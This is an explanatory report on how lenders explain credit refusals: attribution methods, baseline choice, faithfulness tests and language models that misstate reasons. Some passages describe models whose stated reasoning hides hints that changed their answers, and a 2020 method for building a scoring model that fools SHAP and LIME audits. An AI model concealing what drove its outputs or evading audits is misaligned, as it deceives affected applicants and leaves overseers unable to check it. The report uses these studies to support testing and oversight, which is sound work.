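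Lending differs from the tax example in ways that favour the applicant. A tax chatbot depends on what the user types, and users leave things out. A lender explains a decision it has already made, using its own records, so it has less excuse for a mistake. A taxpayer can also look up the tax code, at least in principle, while the example applicant has never seen the points table. A lender adopting the milder recommendation could promise that nobody will lose out by following its explanations. For instance, it could accept a late request for review from someone whose explanation had wrongly suggested that there was nothing to dispute.

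UNC School of Law reports that agencies mostly evaluate these tools by asking whether users were satisfied. That would be a poor test for a lender to copy, because people can be satisfied with a wrong explanation.

### What explanations do to readers

An early experiment suggested that an explanation may not need any content to gain people's trust. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues gave 30 people a mock nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for their mother, who disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

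Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad. Four of the ten people in each of the other two groups did, and those groups reported similar levels of trust in the app. The result is only a hint, because the groups were small and all the participants had a background in IT. But a lender can easily write the equivalent of an empty explanation: "We could not approve your loan because your application did not meet the criteria used by our system."

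A larger online experiment tested false explanations with 589 people in the US. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) analysed their 11,780 ratings of news headlines. Participants rated how true each headline was from 1 to 5, received feedback from an AI system, and could then change their rating. Some saw only a verdict of true or false, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. The feedback was sometimes deliberately wrong.

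| Wrong feedback | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | Up 0.71 points | Down 1.72 points |
| Extra effect of an explanation | Up another 0.32 | Down another 0.72 |

Wrong explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better protected. Explanations with faulty logic were less convincing, but this would rarely help a refused applicant. The false sentence about income, for example, is logical, and only someone with the points table could tell it is false.

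Danry and colleagues selected the best of the generated explanations, so the experiment shows what effect good false explanations can have, not how often a lender's model would produce them. It also did not test a warning, because participants learned only at the end that some of the feedback was deceptive.

Other studies found that explanations can reduce trust or reliance. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to use an AI's prediction to help judge whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Those given "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but not faithful, were less likely to follow the AI. Participants leaned towards their own intuition. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents that plan their own actions, full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation. The researchers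 suspected that the explanations were too long or complicated. Shorter ones that covered only why the agent chose one action over another did better.

So explanations do not always increase trust. Readers may resist them more when they already have their own view of the question, as people often have about songs. Someone refused a loan knows their own finances but not the lender's rule, so they probably have less basis for doubting a confident paragraph from the lender. This is an inference, since none of these participants had received a refusal.

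There is even less evidence on warnings. Researchers at Aalto University in Finland asked people to do a letter-recognition task once alone and once supposedly with help from an AI. People did better when they believed they had help, even if they had been told that the AI was unreliable, according to FCAI's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*. The warning did not remove their expectations of the system. But this finding is about task performance, not belief in false statements, and about a general warning of unreliability, not a label that directs the reader to another document.

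None of these experiments tested whether a label makes refused applicants rely less on an explanation, or whether an explanation makes them more or less willing to appeal. A clear explanation might encourage appeals by revealing a mistake, or discourage them by making a wrong decision seem fair. A lender could find out by randomly giving refused applicants the notice alone, the notice with an accurate explanation, or both with a label, and counting disputes and new applications. It could not ethically send them false explanations, so studying that case, the most worrying one, would still require a simulation.

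### What a label can and cannot do

The bare phrase "for information only" is a poor label, because official notices are also for information. A better one might be:

> A computer program wrote this summary. Our official reasons are in the notice we sent you on 3 March. If the two differ, rely on the notice.

The label gives the applicant a reason to trust one text over the other, which Moffatt lacked. It helps meet only one of the four conditions for keeping the AI explanation out of the lender's legal reasons: that the applicant knows which document counts.

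This label helps even a careful reader catch only some mistakes. If the summary gives the applicant's income as a reason but the notice lists only card use and payment record, the applicant has reason to doubt the summary. But if the summary says that halving the card balances would have been enough, the applicant can't check that against the notice, which contains nothing about amounts. The label refers the reader to a notice that doesn't cover how much each factor mattered or what to do next, which are the main things the summary was meant to add. The lender therefore has to check these claims before sending them.

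The label fails completely if the notice is missing or too vague to be lawful, because an applicant who turns to the notice will find no reasons to rely on.

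## Whether numerical explanations reflect the real basis of a score

When an added text tells the applicant how much each factor mattered, the figures usually come from a feature attribution. In a simple points table, the lender can calculate the attribution exactly, but the result depends on the baseline it chooses. In a complex model, the lender also has to choose a baseline, and it usually has to estimate the attribution.

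### How an attribution divides a score

The usual method builds on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its contributors. In lending, the method divides the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's among the factors.

Start with the baseline's values for every factor, then switch the factors to the applicant's values one at a time. Each switch moves the score. The size of the move may depend on which factors have already switched, so the method goes through every possible order (24 of them for four factors) and averages the results. In symbols, the share of factor *i* is:

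> φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

*n* is the number of factors. *S* is a group of factors that does not include *i*, |S| is the number of factors in it, and the sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. *v(S)* is the score when the factors in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The second bracket is the change in the score from switching factor *i* to the applicant's value after the factors in *S* have switched. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly those factors come before *i*. These fractions add up to one, so the formula gives a weighted average of the changes.

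The example lender's score is additive, which makes the calculation easy. Switching card use replaces the baseline's card points with the applicant's 40, whatever the other factors are. The second bracket is the same for every group *S*, and the average of identical numbers is that number:

> φᵢ = the applicant's points on factor i − the baseline's average points on factor i

In complex models, the effects of different factors do not add up so neatly. SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, applies the same idea to these models and fills in the factors that have not yet switched with values from other people's records. The number of combinations doubles with every extra factor. Four factors need 16, but a hundred would need more than a million trillion trillion, so the software generally approximates (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*).

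LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) creates many variations on the applicant's data, runs them through the complex model, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, with the closest variations counting most. The weights in that formula are the explanation. They describe how the score responds to small changes in the applicant's data, while SHAP divides the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline score among the inputs.

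LIME and Shapley values can differ even on a points table. Suppose applicants who have used 70 to 90 percent of their card limit get 40 points. If all of LIME's variations fall within that range, the points never change, and LIME gives card use a weight of zero. A Shapley calculation would still show the points the applicant lost on card use.

### One applicant, two baselines

The example lender could compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the cutoff, or with everyone who applied:

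| Factor | Applicant | Average at or just above the cutoff | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 40 | 60 | 20 | 75 | **35** |
| Length of credit history | 55 | 60 | 5 | 70 | 15 |
| Payment record | 70 | 95 | **25** | 100 | 30 |
| Income relative to the loan | 80 | 85 | 5 | 90 | 10 |
| **Total** | **245** | **300** | **55** | **335** | **90** |

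The leading reason is payment record in the first comparison and card use in the second. Both calculations are exact and use the applicant's real points.

Comment 9(b)(2)-5 in the official commentary on US Regulation B gives two example methods for choosing the reasons, as Shanklin and colleagues describe. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people at or slightly above the passing score, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The commentary also allows other methods with similar results, but that standard is hard to apply when the two examples can produce different results.

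The choice of comparison group would not affect a two-reason notice for this applicant, because card use and payment record are the top two reasons either way and Regulation B does not require a ranking. But it would affect the added text. A language model might write that card use "lowered your score more than anything else", which is true compared with all applicants but false compared with those who narrowly passed. The lender can fix this by stating the comparison: "Compared with people who narrowly passed, you lost the most points on your payment record."

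Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much the baseline matters in a complex model. They simulated credit records, trained a model made of many decision trees, and used Shapley values to explain each refusal twice, once against a random sample of applicants who had only just passed and once against the just-passing applicants whom the model treated most like the refused person. The leading reason differed between the two explanations for 32 percent of refused applicants. Errors in the trained model mattered much less. When they replaced the model with the simulation's true risk formula and kept the baseline fixed, the leading reason stayed the same for 93 percent.

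They describe one case in detail, chosen because the change was unusually large. The applicant had a recent, serious late payment and was using 53 percent of the card limit. The random sample also used 53 percent on average, so card use was not a reason in that comparison and the late payment accounted for the whole gap. The more similar applicants had all paid late too but used only 27 percent of their limits, so card use became the main reason.

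Shanklin and colleagues argue for a baseline close to the cutoff, because a notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and is supposed to show where the application fell short. They apply this argument to a procedure that Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, proposed in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. The procedure allows several baselines, including one at the cutoff, but its worked example uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile on each input. An applicant compared with someone that strong may learn more about what makes an excellent borrower than about what they needed to get this loan.

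The argument is convincing, but a baseline near the cutoff hides any weakness that borderline applicants share, as the 53 percent case shows. That applicant could reasonably want to know that heavy card use was a problem, even though many people who narrowly passed had it too.

### Factors that overlap or interact

Credit data contain many inputs that measure nearly the same thing. Suppose the example lender recorded late payments in two inputs that always moved together, and split the points equally between them. Compared with people just above the cutoff, the applicant would lose 12.5 points on each. Card use, at 20 points, would become the leading reason, even though the applicant and the total were unchanged.

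Another common approach is to drop one input and measure how much predictive information is lost. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that this fails when inputs duplicate each other. If two inputs record the same late payment, dropping either one loses nothing, so both look irrelevant even when the late payment is highly informative.

A lender can reduce the problem by treating related inputs as one factor. Sudjianto and Burakov group the card limit, the balance and the proportion in use, because the proportion is the balance divided by the limit. Changing only one of them would create a record that no real person could have. But the lender cannot tell from the group's result which input to name. "Your card balances were too high" could be wrong if the applicant had an ordinary balance and an unusually low limit.

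When inputs overlap, a model can also rely heavily on one that adds little information. Once a lender knows about someone's late payments, their card use may add little information about whether they will repay, since both can reflect the same financial stress. If the model still gives card use a large contribution to the score, the attribution correctly describes the cause of the refusal, but it is poor evidence that the lender was justified in relying so heavily on card use.

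Other factors matter only in combination. In the detailed case from Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet the length of the credit history counted against the applicant when compared with the random sample. The researchers had built in a rule under which a short history means lower risk for people who use a lot of their credit. A language model given "length of credit history" as an adverse factor would probably write that the history was too short, because that is nearly always the problem.

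When factors raise a score only in combination, it is also unclear which reasons are the principal ones. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a model in which a short credit history and high card use together add 4 units of risk, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the joint 4 units equally, so short history and card use get 2 each, and a notice with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting the card use alone would remove all 4 units, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the card data were wrong, nothing in the notice would lead the applicant to check them.

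A lender could instead rank each factor by what would happen if it alone changed, but this fails in the opposite case. If the model adds a penalty when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are bad, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of the penalty to either factor. Regulation B does not settle which ranking to use. Shanklin and colleagues also leave the question open, but they hold that a lender using the Shapley ranking has to explain why shares of a joint effect should decide what the applicant is told.

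### Tests of faithfulness that disagree

A lender might hope to avoid these arguments by measuring which explanation is the most faithful. Shanklin and colleagues examined eight published ways of doing that and found that they test for different things:

- Some check whether the attributions predict how far the score moves when the inputs change.
- Some alter the factors that the explanation names and check that the score moves a lot.
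- Some keep the named factors, alter or remove everything else, and check that the score holds up.

These tests of whether an explanation reflects the model can disagree, even though each seems reasonable. Shanklin and colleagues built a small model with four yes-or-no inputs, along with three candidate explanations of the same result, and applied one test of each kind. Each explanation came first on one test, so the choice of test decided which was "most faithful".

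The example proves that such reversals can happen, but not how often. The tests can disagree when factors interact, but not in the example lender's table if the baseline and the number of reasons stay fixed and the tests use the point total. When the baseline is people just above the cutoff, card use and payment record account for 45 of the 55 missing points, more than any other pair, so that pair scores best whether the lender changes the named factors or all the others.

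Shanklin and colleagues therefore look for the test that fits what readers are supposed to learn from a particular explanation, rather than for one correct test. A vendor's claim that its explanations are "98 percent faithful" would mean little unless the vendor also named the test and the baseline.

### How explanation tools performed on lending models

Blattner and colleagues ran the most thorough public test on lending models, for the US non-profit FinRegLab. They used real credit records from 2009 to 2017 and took 3,000 applicants whom a model had rejected for a predicted chance of default above 10 percent. Tools from five companies and four open-source tools each had to name four factors behind every rejection.

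Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers tested the answers indirectly. In one test they looked for another applicant who closely matched the rejected person on the four named factors. If the model approved this lookalike, something other than the four factors must have mattered. The table shows how often that happened, so lower figures are better:

| How the tool chose the four factors | Lookalikes approved, complex models | Lookalikes approved, logistic regression |
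|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest harmful contributions | 4% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% |
| Random choice | 33% | 27% |

The better SHAP tools worked well on logistic regression, which is a simple, traditional scoring method, and on the complex models, which were a neural network and a large set of decision trees. This is good evidence that people can explain a complex model's refusals, at least to some extent. However, LIME was only slightly better than picking factors at random on the complex models.

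Small choices in how a lender sets up a tool also mattered. Two of the SHAP tools ranked factors by the size of their contribution and ignored its direction. Such a tool can list an excellent income as a reason for refusal just because income had a large effect. On the complex models, 24 percent of lookalikes were approved for the worse of these two tools, compared with at most 6 percent for the tools that counted only harmful contributions.

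In the other test, the researchers improved the four named factors and measured how far the predicted risk fell. SHAP again did better on the complex models. But on logistic regression, improving LIME's factors lowered the predicted chance of default by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with 7 for SHAP's, even though SHAP had looked more faithful on the same model in the first test. The comparison included only four SHAP tools and three LIME tools, so the gap may be partly due to chance, but Shanklin and colleagues describe this kind of reversal.

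Even two of the better SHAP tools shared, on average, only 1.8 of the four factors they each listed for the same applicant and the same complex model. Blattner and colleagues found that much of the difference involved closely related inputs, such as different measures of late payment. Grouping the inputs into 14 broader categories raised the overlap only to about 2.3. An applicant could therefore get partly different reasons depending on which vendor the lender hired, even if all the vendors were competent.

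The study has important gaps. The data provider required the researchers to hide many of the inputs' names, so they could not test the last step, in which a lender turns an input into words on a notice. Their models had also been tested and revised much less than a working lender's. Still, a lender could run both tests on its own system, which would address the failure CFPB examiners found at some auto lenders, who had never validated their reasons.

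### Choosing convenient reasons

A dishonest lender can hide discrimination from SHAP and LIME. Both tools work by scoring altered applications, many of which don't resemble any real applicant's data. The lender could build a model that recognises these artificial cases and scores them by an innocent rule, while scoring real people by a discriminatory one. Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated this against both tools in 2020.

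Most lenders don't need to go that far, because they can choose among legitimate methods. Shanklin and colleagues cite work from 2018 and 2022 on how this freedom lets firms select explanations that are hard to contest. The example lender might prefer to emphasize card use, perhaps because its payment data come from a supplier with a poor record of accuracy. If it compared the applicant with everyone who applied, card use would rank first. Every number would be correct, but the applicant would have less reason to check the payment data.

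The 32 percent figure from Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation gives some idea of how much a lender can change the stated reasons by choosing a different baseline, even if it only compares applicants with people who narrowly passed. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because the notice does not have to mention the baseline. A lender can show good faith by choosing its method and baseline before it sees any results, recording why, and using them for everyone. An auditor could then rerun the calculation with another baseline and see whose reasons change.

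### Using a simpler model instead

A lender can avoid estimated attributions by using a model that people can read directly, such as the example lender's table or SCHUFA's new score. The usual objection is that simple models predict less accurately.

Blattner and colleagues report how often different models gave a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who did not. Logistic regression did so about 82% of the time, and the best complex models did so about 87% of the time. The difference matters to applicants as well as lenders, because a less accurate model tends to refuse more people who would have repaid.

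But this comparison probably overstates how much worse simple models perform. The logistic regression used a small set of inputs and the complex models used hundreds, so some of the gap may come from the extra inputs. A small neural network that also used few inputs scored only 80 in 100, slightly worse than logistic regression.

Some designs are compromises between the two. The participating companies built six models of their own for the study. One was a set of decision trees in which each input could push the risk in only one direction, and another combined several simple linear models. The study does not report which result belongs to which model, but five of the six got at least 86 pairs in 100 right and the sixth got 84, so at least one of these two designs came close to the best complex models. The one-direction constraint is especially useful for an added text. If higher card use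 can never improve the score, the lender can tell any applicant that lower card use would not have hurt it, provided nothing else changed.

These results come from 2023 and from models that no lender used. Lenders with different data could find a larger or smaller gap, so they would have to build both kinds of model and compare them.

Zest AI (2025) argues that lenders do not need to make this trade-off. Its white paper criticises attempts to steer the industry towards "interpretable" models and reports the company's own experiment, which it says confirms that its explanations are accurate. The company sells complex lending models, so it has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Blattner and colleagues tested its tools along with others, but the published results conceal which company made each tool, so they neither confirm nor contradict the claim.

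Even with a simple model, a lender that wants to rank its reasons has to choose a baseline. In a table with four rows, the applicant's leading reason changed from payment record to card use when the baseline changed. With a table like that, the lender can skip the ranking and show the applicant's points, the maximum for each factor and the passing score, none of which depends on a comparison with other people.

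## Whether language models report the real basis of a score

An attribution is a row of numbers that someone has to turn into sentences. Language models do this fluently, but the sentences can be wrong even when the numbers are right. The example lender refused the second applicant because of a low income score, despite full marks for card use and payment record. A language model explaining that refusal could get a direction wrong and write that the applicant's card balances had lowered the score. It could also leave out the income, or invent a reason the lender never considered, such as a recent change of job.

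How often a language model reports the real basis of a score depends mainly on whether it has the attribution in its prompt, has only the applicant's data and the result, or made the decision itself.

### Rewording an attribution

When the prompt includes the attribution, the model only has to restate it. Geng and colleagues tested such "translators" and found one error in 3,000 lists, where a model changed a factor counting late payments over the past two years into one covering the past two months.

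Pratama and Tseng tested prose explanations written by Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters that Microsoft released in 2023. Their prompt included the applicant's profile, the predicted probability of default, and the four factors with the largest attributions, each with its size and direction. They instructed the model to put these factors into prose, not to work out reasons of its own.

In the one case they audited, a 34-year-old renter who earned $92,000 had asked to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The scoring system put the chance of default at 94 percent. The size of the loan had the largest attribution, almost three times the next, but the written explanation left it out. The explanation listed four factors as raising the risk: renting, the business venture, the income and the applicant's age. According to the attributions, only renting raised it, and the other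 three lowered it.

The text opened by calling the risk high "due to their age". Age was not among the four factors supplied, so the model presumably took it from the profile. No US lender would want to send this text, given the law on age discrimination in credit.

Pratama and Tseng suggest that what the model had learned about credit in general overrode the attributions. That fits the business venture, which many people would call risky, but not the income, since a high income usually counts in a borrower's favour. A simpler explanation is that the prompt labelled the case as high risk, and the model then treated whatever it found in the profile as a reason for that label.

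The attributions were also unstable. Pratama and Tseng had averaged the results of SHAP and LIME, which shared eight of their ten leading factors but ordered them quite differently. Across 100 loans, income pushed the risk in its more common direction only 53 percent of the time. Some of this variation is real, because the same income can be reassuring for a small loan and worrying for a large one, so a lender can't catch mistakes with a general rule such as "income always helps". But the variation doesn't excuse the mistake in this case, because the prompt gave the correct direction for this applicant.

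Pratama and Tseng acknowledge that one text from a small, old model cannot establish an error rate. The text does show that a careful prompt does not guarantee a faithful result.

#### Error rates for larger models

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* gives error rates for five more capable models. The researchers took 100 people with an unfavourable prediction from each of four datasets, covering credit, employment and education. Each model wrote an explanation for each person from the three factors with the largest attributions. A different model extracted the claims from each text so the researchers could compare them with the prompt. They checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

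| Model | Correct values | Correct directions | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

All five models usually copied the person's data correctly, but the weaker ones often misstated whether the data had raised or lowered the score. Each text covers three factors, so if the mistakes were independent, about 4 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's texts would contain at least one such mistake, compared with 16 percent of GPT-4.1's and 64 percent of GPT-4o mini's.

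In 86 percent of the direction errors, the model cited a factor that counted in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal, as Phi-2 had done. The researchers call these statements "plausible falsehoods" and found two ways they arise.

Sometimes a model's expectations override the attribution. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, reasoning that longer experience means more commitment. In other cases nothing in the prompt supports the refusal, so the model makes something up. For a third of the students, all three leading factors pointed towards passing. Two of the models told some of these students that they had "faced challenges in the past", although they had never failed a class.

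The 1970s German credit data were especially hard for the language models because some values that sound bad, including a "critical" credit history, had lowered the predicted risk. GPT-4o mini never described these values correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80 to 94 percent of the time, still well below their usual accuracy. A faithful sentence about such a value would sound wrong to most readers, so a reviewer who judged texts by whether they made sense might change it to a false one. The lender should also ask why a critical credit history lowers the predicted risk in its scoring model.

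Zandi, Kostesku and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Credit Risk with Large Language Models*, found the same pattern with US mortgage data. They compared two models they had fine-tuned for the task, one small and one large, with the commercial model Gemini 2.5, which they used without fine-tuning. The models' texts reliably identified the influential factors, but less reliably gave the direction of each factor's effect.

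They also compared scoring the loans from the usual table of data, from a network of connections between loans, and from both together. This choice affected how well the texts matched the evidence more than the choice of language model did. That is consistent with the large gaps between models in the table above, where the kind of evidence stayed the same. It suggests that a lender whose scoring system is hard to summarise can't make the texts match the evidence just by using a better language model.

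Zandi and colleagues showed credit professionals and lay people explanations based on both kinds of data, and the professionals demanded stronger evidence. The person affected by a decision is usually a lay reader, and so is less likely to notice that a claim lacks support.

One of the main things a friendly paragraph adds to a US notice is whether each factor raised or lowered the score, and models make some of their most harmful mistakes about this.

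### Errors that affect some groups more than others

A model can treat every applicant alike and still give some groups less accurate explanations. In the employment data, 53 percent of women and 26 percent of men had one to five years of experience. Because GPT-4o mini nearly always got that factor wrong, it gave only 37 percent of women the correct direction for their most important factor, compared with 70 percent of men.

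*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* investigated the source of such gaps by generating each text with the person's protected attributes in the prompt, with them left out, and with one of them changed. The same factor produced a similar gap between younger and older employees. Relabelling young employees as older, while leaving their other data alone, changed the share of correct directions only from 34 to 32 percent. The gap therefore came from the employees' work histories, and hiding their age or sex from the language model would not have closed it.

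Other differences did come from the race label. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the five models on direction, sometimes added a sentence saying that race and gender had played no role in a law school's decision. It did so for 38 percent of non-white applicants and 12 percent of white ones. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the figure fell to 10 percent. The sentence is true, but it took up space in explanations limited to 250 words. Explanations for non-white applicants covered about 15 percent of the less important factors when the prompt gave their race, and 28 percent when it did not.

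GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28 percent of its texts to students in poor health and 2 percent of its texts to other students. In nearly half of these mentions, it wrote that health affected the result, although the prompt specified that the scoring model had not used health. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively to boys than to girls, and its tone became less positive when the researchers relabelled girls as boys.

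Leaving protected attributes out of the prompt removed most of the differences in content and tone, and using a more accurate model removed the differences in faithfulness. The only setups with no significant differences between groups were GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the protected attributes, though with 100 people per dataset the study could have missed small differences. A lender has little reason to give the model writing the explanation an applicant's sex or ethnic origin if the scoring model never saw it. But omitting these attributes doesn't make a weak model safe, since in one dataset GPT-4o mini misstated women's data more often without them.

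### Explaining a score without the attribution

If another firm produced the score, the lender may have no information on how much each factor contributed to include in the prompt. The language model's explanation of which factors mattered is then a guess.

Geng and colleagues measured how good the guesses are. They trained two scoring models on about 39,000 loans with 24 factors each. One was a logistic regression and the other a set of decision trees. For 500 loans, they gave each language model the applicant's data, the predicted risk and whether the borrower had repaid, and asked for the four most important factors. They then repeated the test with two worked examples in the prompt, taken from the loans with the highest and lowest predicted risk. The table shows how many of the four factors each model got right on average:

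| Model | Logistic regression | With two examples | Decision trees | With two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Picking four of the 24 factors at random would get about 0.7 right on average. Without examples, two of the language models did worse than that on the logistic regression, and none did much better on either scoring model. Their knowledge of credit led them to factors that usually matter, but often not to the ones that mattered here.

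Part of the mismatch may come from how the researchers calculated the correct answers. For the logistic regression, they multiplied each factor's weight by the applicant's value, which amounts to using a baseline of zero for every factor. A language model has no way to infer that baseline, but it would have no way to infer a lender's choice of baseline either.

The examples helped more with the logistic regression, where each factor has the same weight for every applicant. In the decision trees, a factor's effect can depend on the rest of the application, so two examples reveal much less. Even in the best result, about half of the listed factors were wrong, which is far too many for a text meant to tell people why the lender refused them.

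A model can explain a decision without an attribution if it can read the rule. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested how well 20 models, from small open ones to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, explained refusals under seven sets of written rules. The rules covered computer-system access and US food assistance, public housing and student aid. Each model received the rules, the request and the decision. The weakest model named a rule that had caused the refusal in 74 percent of its explanations, and the strongest did so in 97 percent.

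Arunkumar V then withheld the rules from one of the best open models, Gemma-4-31B. The share of its explanations that cited something the person could change to reverse the refusal fell from 97 to 58 percent overall, and from 100 to 15 percent for public housing. Benefit rules contain cutoffs and exceptions that nobody could guess from the application alone.

A more capable model might guess better about how lenders or agencies usually decide, but not about the details of a rule it has never seen.

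### A model that explains its own decision

When an employer uses a language model to reject CVs, the model's explanation for a rejection is only another output, and it may not describe what led to the decision.

One way to check is to treat the language model as a scoring system and calculate an attribution for it. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models to estimate the chance that borrowers would repay. They altered the loan data and recorded how the estimates changed, which took about 440 calls to the model for each loan. The models' own explanations of which factors helped or hurt often did not match these measurements.

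The measurements were rough, because the researchers used only four random orders of the factors per loan. They also asked the models about each factor in general, such as whether income helps, but a factor that helps most people can hurt a particular applicant. So some of the mismatches may not be real failures. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better.

#### Tests that change the question or the reasoning

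Researchers can also add a known influence to a prompt and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a nudge towards a particular answer. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. The nudges lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36 percent, but the explanations almost never mentioned them and gave sensible-sounding arguments for the favoured answer.

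An employer could run a similar test by changing the name on a rejected CV. If the model then recommends an interview, its original explanation of "lack of experience" was at best incomplete.

Tamera Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, changed the model's written reasoning instead of the question. They cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the final answer changed. If it stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on that reasoning. How much models relied on their written reasoning varied widely between tasks, and on most tasks the larger models relied on it less.

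Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, may reduce this problem but have not removed it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints to the answer in prompts for two such models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Both rates were higher than those of comparable models without reasoning training.

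Newer models have replaced both, so these percentages are not estimates for a system an employer would use today. Later research still gives little basis for accepting a model's stated reasons without checking them. According to Arunkumar V, studies up to 2026 have found that models' explanations often leave out influential factors, or cite factors that would not be enough to produce the answer. Models also often fail to give a correct counterfactual for their own decisions, though larger ones do better.

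These tests can prove that an explanation is incomplete, but passing them doesn't prove it is faithful. A model that mentions a hint planted by researchers might still omit the influence of an applicant's name on the score.

### Predicting, giving a rationale and explaining

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes three achievements that are easy to confuse. A model *predicts* a decision if it gets the outcome right, *gives a rationale* if it offers reasons that readers find sensible, and *explains* the decision only if there is evidence that its reasons reflect what produced the outcome.

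Wang writes about models that explain human choices, so the argument applies most directly to a loan officer who reads an applicant's file and refuses the loan. A language model might predict the refusal correctly and convincingly blame card balances, when the officer had actually disliked an answer the applicant gave on the phone. A reader couldn't detect the mistake from either the prediction or the explanation.

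Wang argues that researchers who claim a model explains a decision should say exactly what the explanation is about and test it in a way that a system that only makes up explanations would fail. For instance, they could compare the model with a system that predicts the outcome first and then makes up a story about it. If both do equally well, the test has not measured explanation.

One objection is that people are poor judges of their own reasons too. Wang cites an experiment in which researchers secretly switched the option that people had chosen, and many participants then gave convincing reasons for a choice they had never made. If the law accepts a loan officer's account, it may seem unfair to demand more of a machine. Wang replies that researchers already treat people's accounts as evidence to test, not as direct access to the causes. A lender also has less excuse for leaving a scoring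 system's explanation untested, because it can change one fact and rerun the system as often as it likes, which it can't do with a loan officer's decision.

### Training a model to decide and explain

Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, tried to build faithful explanations into the model. Their system, LEXMA, reads a mortgage application, reasons about it, writes an explanation and only then gives a decision. This order is meant to let the explanation help produce the decision instead of justifying it afterwards.

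They started from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and trained it in three stages:

1. The model learned the format from 30,000 loans with explanations and decisions written by GPT-5. If GPT-5's decision differed from what the real lender had done, it got one chance to reconsider.
2. For each of 15,000 further loans, the model wrote several complete answers. An answer earned one point if its decision matched the real lender's and nothing otherwise. Training then made answers that beat the group's average more likely. If six of eight answers were right, for example, the average was 0.75, so each right answer scored +0.25 and each wrong one −0.75.
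3. On 1,000 loans, a separate set of adjustable parameters learned to write for consumers. It earned points for a reading level of eighth grade or below and for polite phrases.

Loan officers see the version from the second stage, and consumers see the version from the third.

Training raised the rate at which the model matched lenders' actual decisions from 62.7 percent for the original Qwen model to 84.5 percent for LEXMA's loan-officer version. GPT-5, without special training, matched 63.9 percent. Lenders had approved about three quarters of the applications, so a program that approved everyone would have been right about 75 percent of the time. Of the three language models, only LEXMA did better than that. XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method, reached 87.5 percent.

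Readers also preferred the new explanations. Three experienced loan professionals chose them over the original model's in 24 of 30 comparisons. Consumers recruited online chose them in 418 of 536, and on average rated their advice 4.1 out of 5 for being concrete and doable, compared with 3.4 for the original model's.

In Wang's terms, this is good evidence that LEXMA predicts decisions and gives rationales that people like, but not that it explains anything. The training rewarded correct decisions, readable sentences and politeness, but never checked whether the decision depended on the reasons in the explanation. The model could reach a decision during its private reasoning and then write an explanation that had no effect on it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a 2026 paper by Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues that Wang cites, states the general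 problem in its title.

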